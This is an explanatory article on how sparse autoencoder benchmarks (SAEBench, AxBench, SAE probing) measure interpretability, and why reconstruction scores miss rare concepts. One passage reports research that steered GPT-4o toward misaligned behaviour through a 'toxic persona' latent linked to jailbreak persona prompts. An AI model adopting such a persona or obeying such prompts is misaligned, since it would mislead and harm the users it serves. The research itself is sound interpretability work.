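# What sparse autoencoder benchmarks such as SAEBench and AxBench measure, and what they miss about discovery

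## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean for one to discover something?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained models compute internally, use SAEs because many of the units correspond to something a person can describe, even though training uses no list of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies.

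Judging an SAE is harder than training one, because nobody has the true list of a language model's concepts to compare it with. Two benchmark suites, SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) and AxBench (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), together score SAEs on how well they reconstruct activations, how easily their units can be described, and how well they handle concepts chosen in advance. Many people want to use SAEs to find things they would not have thought to look for. How relevant the scores are to that purpose depends on how an SAE works and what one means by discovery.

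### Why single neurons mix concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector or activation. Later layers use these vectors to predict the next token, so the vectors are the natural place to look for what the model represents about a text.

In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but a neuron usually doesn't stand for just one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

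The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2024). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data, for example with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. Superposition can arise in training when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. When there are more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, and two features active together interfere with each other, but this is uncommon if most features are inactive most of the time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime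 with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

Recovering the features from the activations is difficult because infinitely many combinations of thousands of feature values would fit the same few hundred activation values. Bricken and colleagues point out that the problem is tractable in principle only because the answer should be sparse, so one can look for a combination with few nonzero entries. Finding an exact solution is still computationally infeasible in general, so they used an SAE as an approximation, partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot use, which would be a problem for anyone trying to learn about the model rather than its data.

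### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation $x$ into a list $z$, usually a much longer one, and the decoder converts $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the standard version, which Gao and colleagues set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the equations are

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

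The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation value of one unit, called a latent. This value varies from token to token, but each latent also has a fixed direction, which is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The rebuilt activation is therefore the sum of these directions, weighted by the activation values, plus an offset. The number of latents is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and analysed one with 4,096 latents in detail.

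Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latent values, multiplied by $\lambda$, a number that the researcher picks. The researcher wants a low L0, the average number of latents active on one token. But the number of active latents changes only in whole steps, so it gives training no useful gradient, and the loss penalizes the sum of the values instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this penalty also shrinks the values of the latents that do fire. The TopK rule avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher controls the number of active latents directly.

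A toy example with two dimensions and three latents illustrates the trade-off. The latents have directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), all offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction and the activation. For the activation (3, 3.5), the scores are 3 for A, 3.5 for B and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.6 for C. A TopK rule with $K = 1$ keeps only C. The decoder returns 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), and the reconstruction error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

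There is also an exact description of the same activation, namely A at 3 together with B at 3.5. It has no error but uses two latents. Under the loss with a penalty, the choice between the two descriptions turns on $\lambda$:

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Sum of latent values | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at 4.6 | 0.09 | 4.6 | 0.550 | 0.136 |
| A at 3, B at 3.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 0.650 | 0.065 |

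Suppose A stood for French text, B for recipes and C for French recipes. A heavy penalty would favour the one narrow concept, and a light penalty would favour the two broad ones. The loss doesn't measure which description matches how the model handles French recipes. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of a specified underlying structure has to be tested separately.

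An SAE also doesn't name its latents. After training, a latent is a direction and a record of which texts activate it, and someone still has to work out what those texts have in common. Because there are thousands of latents, researchers give this job to a language model. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic recipe, in which the language model receives texts on which the latent's activation is high and texts on which it is low, and proposes a concept that the high ones share. This label is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even when the latent is useful.

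### Probes, ablation and steering

The linear probe is one of three further techniques that recur in the benchmarks. It is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept, using examples labeled for whether the concept is present. Its output depends on a weighted sum of the activation's entries, much as a latent's does in a standard SAE. A probe learns its weights from the labels, so someone must have named the concept before training began, whereas a latent learns its weights as the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations sparsely.

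Zero-ablation means setting chosen latents to zero to see what changes. The result depends on how the researcher makes the edit. Suppose she zero-ablates C in the toy case. If she passes the decoder's output on to the model, the activation becomes (0, 0), which also removes the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If she instead subtracts C's contribution from the original activation, (0.24, −0.18) is left. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping this unexplained remainder, since otherwise the measured effect mixes the edit with damage from imperfect reconstruction.

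Steering means changing a model's output by adding to or altering its activations. With an SAE, researchers add a multiple of a latent's direction or hold the latent at a chosen value. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic made a chatbot bring the Golden Gate Bridge into its responses by changing its activations along a single direction. Steering can also help show what a latent represents. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers ranked an SAE's latents by how strongly each one steered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, towards misaligned behaviour. The top latent activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, it activated most strongly on those that try to give the assistant a new character. The researchers started with a question about misalignment, but they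 named this latent "toxic persona" only after studying what activated it and reading what the model wrote under steering.

### Three meanings of discovery

In this literature, "discovery" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. The most modest is finding a concept that the user did not name. Suppose a researcher has news headlines with figures for reader engagement and wants to know which concepts predict it. Movva and colleagues, whose work Peng and colleagues summarise, train an SAE on embeddings of such texts (an embedding is a numerical summary of a whole text), select the latents that predict engagement, and have a language model label them to produce a list of predictive concepts.

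Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher cannot specify it as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. In their example, a researcher can understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines. The same concept can therefore be unknown for one question or researcher and known for another. A known concept is one that the user names and gives to the method as an input.

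From here on, unless noted otherwise, "discovery" means returning an unknown concept in this sense and having that concept pass an independent check. For example, in the headline case, once the concept has a label, people or a language model can mark each headline for it directly and test whether the concept correlates with engagement. As Peng and colleagues observe, the latent is no longer needed at that stage, so a latent that misses some cases can still lead to a sound finding.

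In a more demanding sense, discovery means finding that the model under study represents a variable nobody expected it to represent. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose sparse coding method differs slightly from an ordinary SAE, gave a language model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model finished the couplet with "rabbit". Immediately after the first line, before the model had written any of the second, a unit for "rabbit" was already active, alongside one for words that rhyme with "it". Interventions supported the interpretation that the model had the rhyme ready in advance. The concept of a rabbit is ordinary, but its appearance that early was unexpected. When the model added 36 and 59, the same researchers found one unit for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, which together yield 95. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports a related finding,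 in which SAEs led researchers to directions that indicate whether a model has knowledge about the person or thing a prompt mentions. Manipulating those directions changed how often the model refused to answer or made something up.

Peng and colleagues also count the rhyme and addition cases as discoveries of unknown concepts, and by their definition they are. But a claim that a model uses a variable needs experiments on the model, whereas researchers can test whether surprise predicts clicks by checking the headlines, without the SAE. It is also unsettled whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description that people apply afterwards. Bricken and colleagues explicitly took no position, although they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested some existence beyond any single model.

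The most ambitious meaning of discovery is finding a concept that is new to humans. The clearest attempt did not use an SAE. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess through self-play. The researchers searched its internal representations for directions that account for sequences of moves, then kept only those that helped a second AI system with a chess task and contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. Four leading grandmasters studied positions illustrating the concepts and afterwards chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The study had only four players, but it tested novelty and usefulness separately, which is rare for claims of this kind. More recently, the interpretability company Goodfire claims to have identified a new class of biomarkers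 for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood by studying Pleiades, a model of epigenetic data. The company also reports that a simple classifier based on these biomarkers generalised better to an independent group of patients than earlier classes of biomarker.

### The two benchmark suites

SAEBench is mainly meant for comparing SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues group its eight metrics under four headings. Reconstruction measures how much of the model's performance survives, at a given sparsity, when rebuilt activations replace the originals. Interpretability uses a language model to judge how well a description of a latent predicts where the latent activates. Concept detection includes sparse probing and feature absorption, which both test whether individual latents line up with concepts. Disentanglement tests whether separate concepts sit in separate latents.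 Its four metrics are spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, unlearning, and RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact about an entity without changing related facts. The team trained over 200 SAEs for the suite, covering seven architectures, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They used activations from a middle layer of each of two fairly small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks for coverage.

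AxBench compares SAEs with other methods, including linear probes, fine-tuning and prompting. It tests concept detection (telling whether a text contains a concept) and steering (making a model's answer express one). Wu and colleagues tested both abilities at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which makes eight tasks. For each task, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of an existing collection of SAEs, and a language model then wrote the labelled examples. The concepts therefore began as descriptions of SAE latents, but each one is already known and written out in words when the test starts. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive at either detection or steering. None of SAEBench's eight metrics tests steering towards a named concept, although its unlearning and RAVEL tests also alter latents to change a model's answers.

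## Does better reconstruction make a sparse autoencoder more useful?

Most papers that propose a new kind of SAE judge it on its L0 and how faithfully it reconstructs activations. A higher L0 means more latents fire on each token, which improves reconstruction but makes the description of each activation longer and harder to read. Researchers call this the sparsity-fidelity trade-off and usually draw it as a curve, with one point for each SAE trained at a different L0. A new method counts as progress if it reconstructs better at the same L0.

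### The loss-recovered score

Fidelity can simply mean reconstruction error. But a small error in a direction the model relies on may do more damage than a large one elsewhere, so researchers also look at the model's predictions. They run the model on ordinary text, swap the activation at one layer for the SAE's rebuilt version, and measure the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues convert it into a score called loss recovered:

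$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction left the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it did no better than zeros.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.5, replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises the loss to 2.8, and replacing them with zeros raises it to 12.5. The score is (2.8 − 12.5)/(2.5 − 12.5) = 0.97, close to a perfect 1, even though a 0.3 rise in loss means the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by about a quarter ($e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$). The score is high mostly because zeros raise the loss so much. If they had raised it only to 5.5, the same SAE would have scored 0.90.

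*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes this objection using an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, that scored 98.2% by this measure. But when the SAE's output replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget would. The paper's preferred metric is this compute comparison.

### Why researchers optimised it, and where it breaks down

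When Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench in December 2024, they attributed the field's reliance on sparsity to the lack of a true list of features. L0 and reconstruction error can be measured without such a list, and training already targets both. In a comment on the announcement, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs of about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, each at a different sparsity, cost around $1. At that price a researcher can try many ideas, as long as there is a metric to rank them.

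There is also some evidence that the proxy works. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found that those with lower training loss tended to have more interpretable latents. They relied on this finding when choosing how long to train their largest SAE, but they called the loss an imperfect metric and had little confidence that it was the best one available.

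In the extreme case, the proxy no longer indicates whether an SAE is useful. Karvonen and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, a case that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had also raised. This SAE works like a lookup table, with a latent for every direction in which an activation could point. On each token, only the latent that matches the activation's direction fires, and the reconstruction is perfect. In the toy case of French recipes, the activation (3, 3.5) would have its own latent, with direction (0.65, 0.76) and value 4.61. A recipe with slightly more French in it would have a different latent, and a researcher could not tell from these latents that French and recipes vary separately.

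A wider SAE can reach a lower reconstruction error more easily because it has more latents to choose from, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns against comparing this error between SAEs of different widths. Perfect reconstruction is also easy without sparsity. SAEBench includes as a baseline principal component analysis, a standard method that describes activations along perpendicular directions. It reconstructs them perfectly, but nearly every component is active on every token.

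### Reconstruction against the other SAEBench metrics

These are extreme cases, and an ordinary SAE might still become more useful as it reconstructs better. We can check this with SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from the architecture, the width or the L0. The seven architectures include the standard ReLU version and TopK. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. In JumpReLU, each latent fires only above a threshold learned in training. Gated SAEs change the network's structure, and p-annealing changes the loss.

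The seventh is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed to stop narrow latents from crowding out broad ones. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks. A larger one can save on active latents by having separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and then no latent for punctuation in general is left. This is feature splitting. The Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and asks several nested groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation on their own. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

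$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes. In the toy case, suppose the smallest group has two latents and has to rebuild French novels, English recipes and French recipes. The broad directions for French and for recipes can do this exactly. No pair that includes the narrow French-recipe direction can, because latents never take negative values. The narrow direction can still come third. The extra constraints cost some accuracy, so by the usual measure a Matryoshka SAE is a slight step backwards.

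On Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. But at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200, the Matryoshka SAE scored best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, feature absorption (where a general latent fails to fire on cases where a more specific one fires instead), RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. It led by 30 to 40% on the absorption and spurious-correlation metrics. Among the smaller reversals, Gated SAEs reconstructed better than p-annealing SAEs but did worse on absorption.

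The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared above an L0 of 200. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends, but there was no advantage on spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues think the small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for tests that depend on them. That is plausible, but the strongest evidence against the proxy then comes from one layer of one model. Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the benchmark and Matryoshka papers, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

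The effect of width is a second reason to doubt the proxy. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, both loss recovered and the automated interpretability score generally improved, but most architectures got worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting is the cause. They also considered whether the spurious-correlation scores fell because the test zero-ablates a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger SAE. When they repeated the test with 5 to 500 latents, most architectures still declined with width. In these results, ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs both improved, although ReLU started from the lowest scores.

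Training time may account for part of the decline. All the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, but wider ones need more. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as width to the power 0.6, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about five times as many tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final score on many metrics within the first 50 million tokens. They also tested Gemma Scope, a separately trained collection with up to a million latents per SAE, and again found that reconstruction improved with width while concept separation got worse.

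Nor is there an L0 that suits every purpose:

| Metric | Effect of greater width | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves | High |
| Automated interpretability | Improves | Low |
| Feature absorption | Worsens, though only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worsens for most architectures, improves for Matryoshka | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worsens in Gemma Scope | Above 400 |
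| Sparse probing | Little difference | Moderate, but above 200 for ReLU |

Sparse autoencoders also did best on RAVEL with an L0 above 400, well outside the range of 20 to 200 that most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and decline to combine the metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

Reconstruction still matters. Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs, and the ReLU results mostly support this. ReLU was the worst architecture at reconstruction and also scored below the others on four of the metrics for concepts. But ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all at picking out a named concept with a single latent, and they were comparable to the rest at unlearning. Good reconstruction is therefore best understood as a minimum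 requirement. An SAE has to preserve enough information for concepts to be found, but beyond that point better reconstruction is little evidence that its latents match concepts.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that wider SAEs generally did better on its own measures of quality, including whether some latent matches a labelled concept and whether simple patterns of words explain when latents fire. This is compatible with SAEBench's less favourable result for size. A wider SAE can be more likely to contain a good latent for a given concept and also more likely to scatter related information over other latents, which makes the concept harder to remove completely.

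### What an average leaves out

All of these comparisons use concepts common enough that somebody could build a test for them. Discovery poses a further problem because reconstruction error is an average over tokens. If an autoencoder misses a variable that appears on very few tokens, the error barely rises.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how little an SAE's reconstruction error rises when it has no latent for a feature. Suppose the feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, where it adds a vector of length $m$ to the activation, at right angles to everything else. The SAE can still reconstruct the rest of the activation. Its squared error rises by $m^2$ only on the tokens that have the feature, so the average rises by about $p \cdot m^2$.

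With $m = 1$, dropping a feature that fires once in a hundred tokens adds 0.01 to the average error. Dropping one that fires once in a million adds 0.000001, which is 10,000 times less. Because the magnitude is squared, the rare feature would need to be 100 times as large to add the same error. If its direction overlaps with those of other features, their latents can rebuild part of it, so dropping it adds even less error. The error doesn't depend on what the feature represents, so dropping a feature for a punctuation mark adds as much as dropping one for a sign of deception if both have the same $p$ and $m$.

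The loss-recovered score is unlikely to reveal the gap. SAEBench computes the score on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens probably won't fire anywhere in that sample.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a formal version of this argument. They assume that features lie at right angles and that each latent serves only one feature. The expected loss is then

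$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE devotes to it, and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature given those latents. Training becomes a matter of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. In the simplest case every feature is either present at strength 1 or absent. A feature without a latent costs 1 whenever it occurs, and a feature with a latent costs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Adding the latent therefore saves $p_i(1 - \lambda)$, and the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent features. A wider SAE works its way down the list in order of frequency.

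Some features may make rare ones even harder to find. A feature can vary continuously over several dimensions, for example around a circle, and an SAE can keep reducing its error on the circle by covering it with more and narrower latents. If the feature is common, those latents go to it instead of to rarer features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single feature of this kind caused an SAE with 100 million latents to find only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also let the feature's strength vary, which they consider more realistic, a few latents were enough to cover it and the problem went away. They also acknowledge that real features are not at right angles and that absorption breaks their assumption about latents.

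### Evidence that SAEs miss rare concepts

Results from a large model support the prediction about frequency. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then searched for latents that represent chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. They then had the model describe what those latents respond to, and asked a human rater whether any description picked out the concept. The SAEs nearly always had latents for elements that appeared often in the training text, and lacked them for the rarest.

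The cut-off was surprisingly regular. An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million latents ever fired, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working latents. They found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest SAE, although the model could list them all and name tens of streets in many of them.

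*Scaling Monosemanticity* also notes that the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so the experiment can't show whether the SAE failed to learn rare concepts or the model represented them less distinctly. In the calculation above, rare concepts may have a smaller $m$ as well as a smaller $p$. The paper adds that information about a concept can remain even without a dedicated latent. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. This may be enough for a known concept, since the user can look for the combination, but someone reading through latents one by one in search of something new would probably notice only the two familiar parts.

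The same difficulty appears in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes in a collection of bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved through the latent matched to purple underparts showed a bird with purple underparts. According to the paper, the attribute is too rare in the collection for the SAE to have learned a latent for it.

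Both studies could count what was missing only because they began with a list of names. Another approach is to study the reconstruction error itself. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) subtracted the SAE's output from the original activation and tried to predict the remainder from the activation with a linear map. This would fail if the remainder were random noise. On two Gemma models and a Llama model, the map accounted for about half of the remainder, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. They ruled out the simplest explanation, that the map was only correcting latent values that training had made too small. They interpret the result to mean that SAEs largely fail to learn some sizeable linear parts of the activations, and that the predictable part of the error contains features the SAE has yet to learn.

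The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in size as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0 in the middle layers of the Gemma models. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on it, that SAE reconstructed its input less well and had less interpretable latents than one trained on the predictable part. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Extra width therefore seems to recover only some of what smaller SAEs miss. These measurements are averages over about 247,000 tokens, so they show how much an SAE leaves out but can't identify a feature that fires once in a million tokens.

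### Training on a narrower subject

If frequency decides which features get latents, one remedy is to train on text where the wanted features are more common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small sample of physics papers to retrieve about 14 million tokens of related text, then used that text to further train an SAE originally trained on general web text. The resulting SAE had latents associated with a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers, many of them physics terms, than an SAE further trained on the general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar pattern. SAEs trained only on clinical text left smaller errors than Gemma Scope's general SAEs, and those errors contained less linear structure.

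Muhamed and colleagues also changed what the training minimises. In place of the average loss they used a tilted loss,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and a larger $t$ gives more weight to the worst examples. Take 99 tokens with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 5. The average is 0.149, so the bad token hardly registers. With $t = 10$ the tilted loss is 4.54, close to the worst case. Muhamed and colleagues report that this covers more of the rare concepts, at the price of less precise control over individual ones. However, the formula gives weight to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, whatever the reason. A rare feature with a small magnitude would still add little to the loss on its own tokens, and the SAE could go on ignoring it.

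Specialised training requires the user to supply only some text on the subject, whereas a probe requires the concept itself. This suits a physicist who wants to know what a model represents about physics, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know which subject an unexpected variable belongs to.

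## What do sparse probing and the absorption score measure?

Sparse probing and the absorption score are SAEBench's two metrics for concept detection. Both start from a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents detect the concept. The absorption score measures how much of the concept is captured by latents other than those that appear to represent it. Karvonen and colleagues call both metrics diagnostic, to distinguish them from tests on tasks that people might want an SAE for.

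### Sparse probing, step by step

For example, the concept might be positive sentiment in product reviews. The benchmark starts with 4,000 training reviews, labelled for sentiment and cut to 128 tokens. It runs the language model on each review, passes the activations through the SAE's encoder, and averages each latent's value over the review's tokens. For every latent, it subtracts the mean value on negative reviews from the mean value on positive ones. It then uses logistic regression to train a linear probe on the $k$ latents with the largest differences. The score is the probe's accuracy on 1,000 held-out reviews.

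Karvonen and colleagues repeat this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks are to identify a person's profession from a short biography, the category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a document, the programming language of a piece of code, and the topic of a news article. They use $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on $k$ = 1, because a concept with a single latent is the easiest for a person to interpret.

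The latent with the largest difference in mean activation isn't always the best classifier. Suppose that half the reviews are positive, and that one latent has the value 10 on 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones, and is otherwise zero. Its means are 6 and 4, so the difference is 2. Another latent has the value 1 on every positive review and 0 on every negative one, so its difference is 1. With $k = 1$ the benchmark picks the first latent and gets an accuracy of 60%, although the second would have given 100%. With $k = 2$ the probe has both latents and can reach 100%. Karvonen and colleagues chose to select latents this way because it takes little compute and because Gurnee and others, who introduced this kind of test for neurons in 2023, found that it did about as well as more complex rules.

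All the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B clearly beat the 0.65 accuracy of a probe that uses single entries of the activation vector. Their lead over principal components also grew as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. But the SAEs' scores were noisy and close together, so this metric does little to distinguish architectures.

This procedure uses the labels both to select the latents and to train the probe, so a high score means that someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can find a latent that tracks it. Without the labels, they would have to notice that latent among thousands of others.

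### Do SAE probes beat ordinary probes?

An SAE can outscore every other SAE in SAEBench without being a good way to detect anything. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether having an SAE helps people detect a concept. They expected an advantage where labels are few or unreliable. An ordinary probe must learn a weight for each of the thousands of entries in an activation vector, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in a small training set. A probe on 16 latents learns only 16 weights, and if the latents match real concepts, the patterns it can learn should be more sensible.

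They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, some of them deliberately hard. The tasks include telling whether a newspaper headline made the front page and whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran most experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. They chose latents by the absolute difference in means and probed only the last token of each text. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

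Trying more methods makes it more likely that one will do well on the test data by chance. To avoid crediting SAEs for this, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, with a toolkit of the same five plus SAE probes. In each toolkit they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. SAE probes help only if the second toolkit does better. This procedure is unreliable when the validation data are misleading, so in the tests with wrong labels and altered texts they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

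| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 training examples | Two toolkits | Slightly worse with SAE probes |
| Data scarcity | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Two toolkits | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples positive | Two toolkits | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
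| Distribution shift | Test texts altered on eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets in the standard condition, and on as many as 40 in the harder conditions. But choosing them in those cases didn't improve the average result on the test data.

One of the altered tasks was originally to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. One latent, which a language model had labelled "mentions of living rooms", did this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. When they tested the latent on the phrase in 15 other languages, it was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. The label was right for the texts it was based on, but a reader could not have learned from those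 texts that the latent would fail on French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by the relevance of their labels, then rebuilt the probes using only the top-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, the AUC was 0.024 and 0.052 higher with the top-ranked latent alone than with all eight. These gains were small compared with the losses from the altered texts, so the researchers concluded that the latents themselves generalised badly.

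The team was more hopeful at first. An earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels, based on over 60 datasets, was originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising results that vanished once they found a strong baseline. A typical example involved probes that read the whole text. In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset when each latent was represented by its highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share dropped to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to attend to.

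They acknowledge that probing is still a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only slightly. They also acknowledge that someone might find a better way to build SAE probes, but argue that the same effort should then go into improving the baselines.

The 113 datasets have since become a benchmark. *SAE Probes Benchmark* (sae-probes), a software package, runs the tasks on any SAE that a user can load with SAELens, a widely used library. It offers the standard, scarce and imbalanced conditions, recommends the standard one for comparing SAEs, and gives an example with $k$ = 1 and 16. It can also train the ordinary probes on the same data. Users need those results to judge whether even the best SAE is worth using for the task.

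### What a good score can hide

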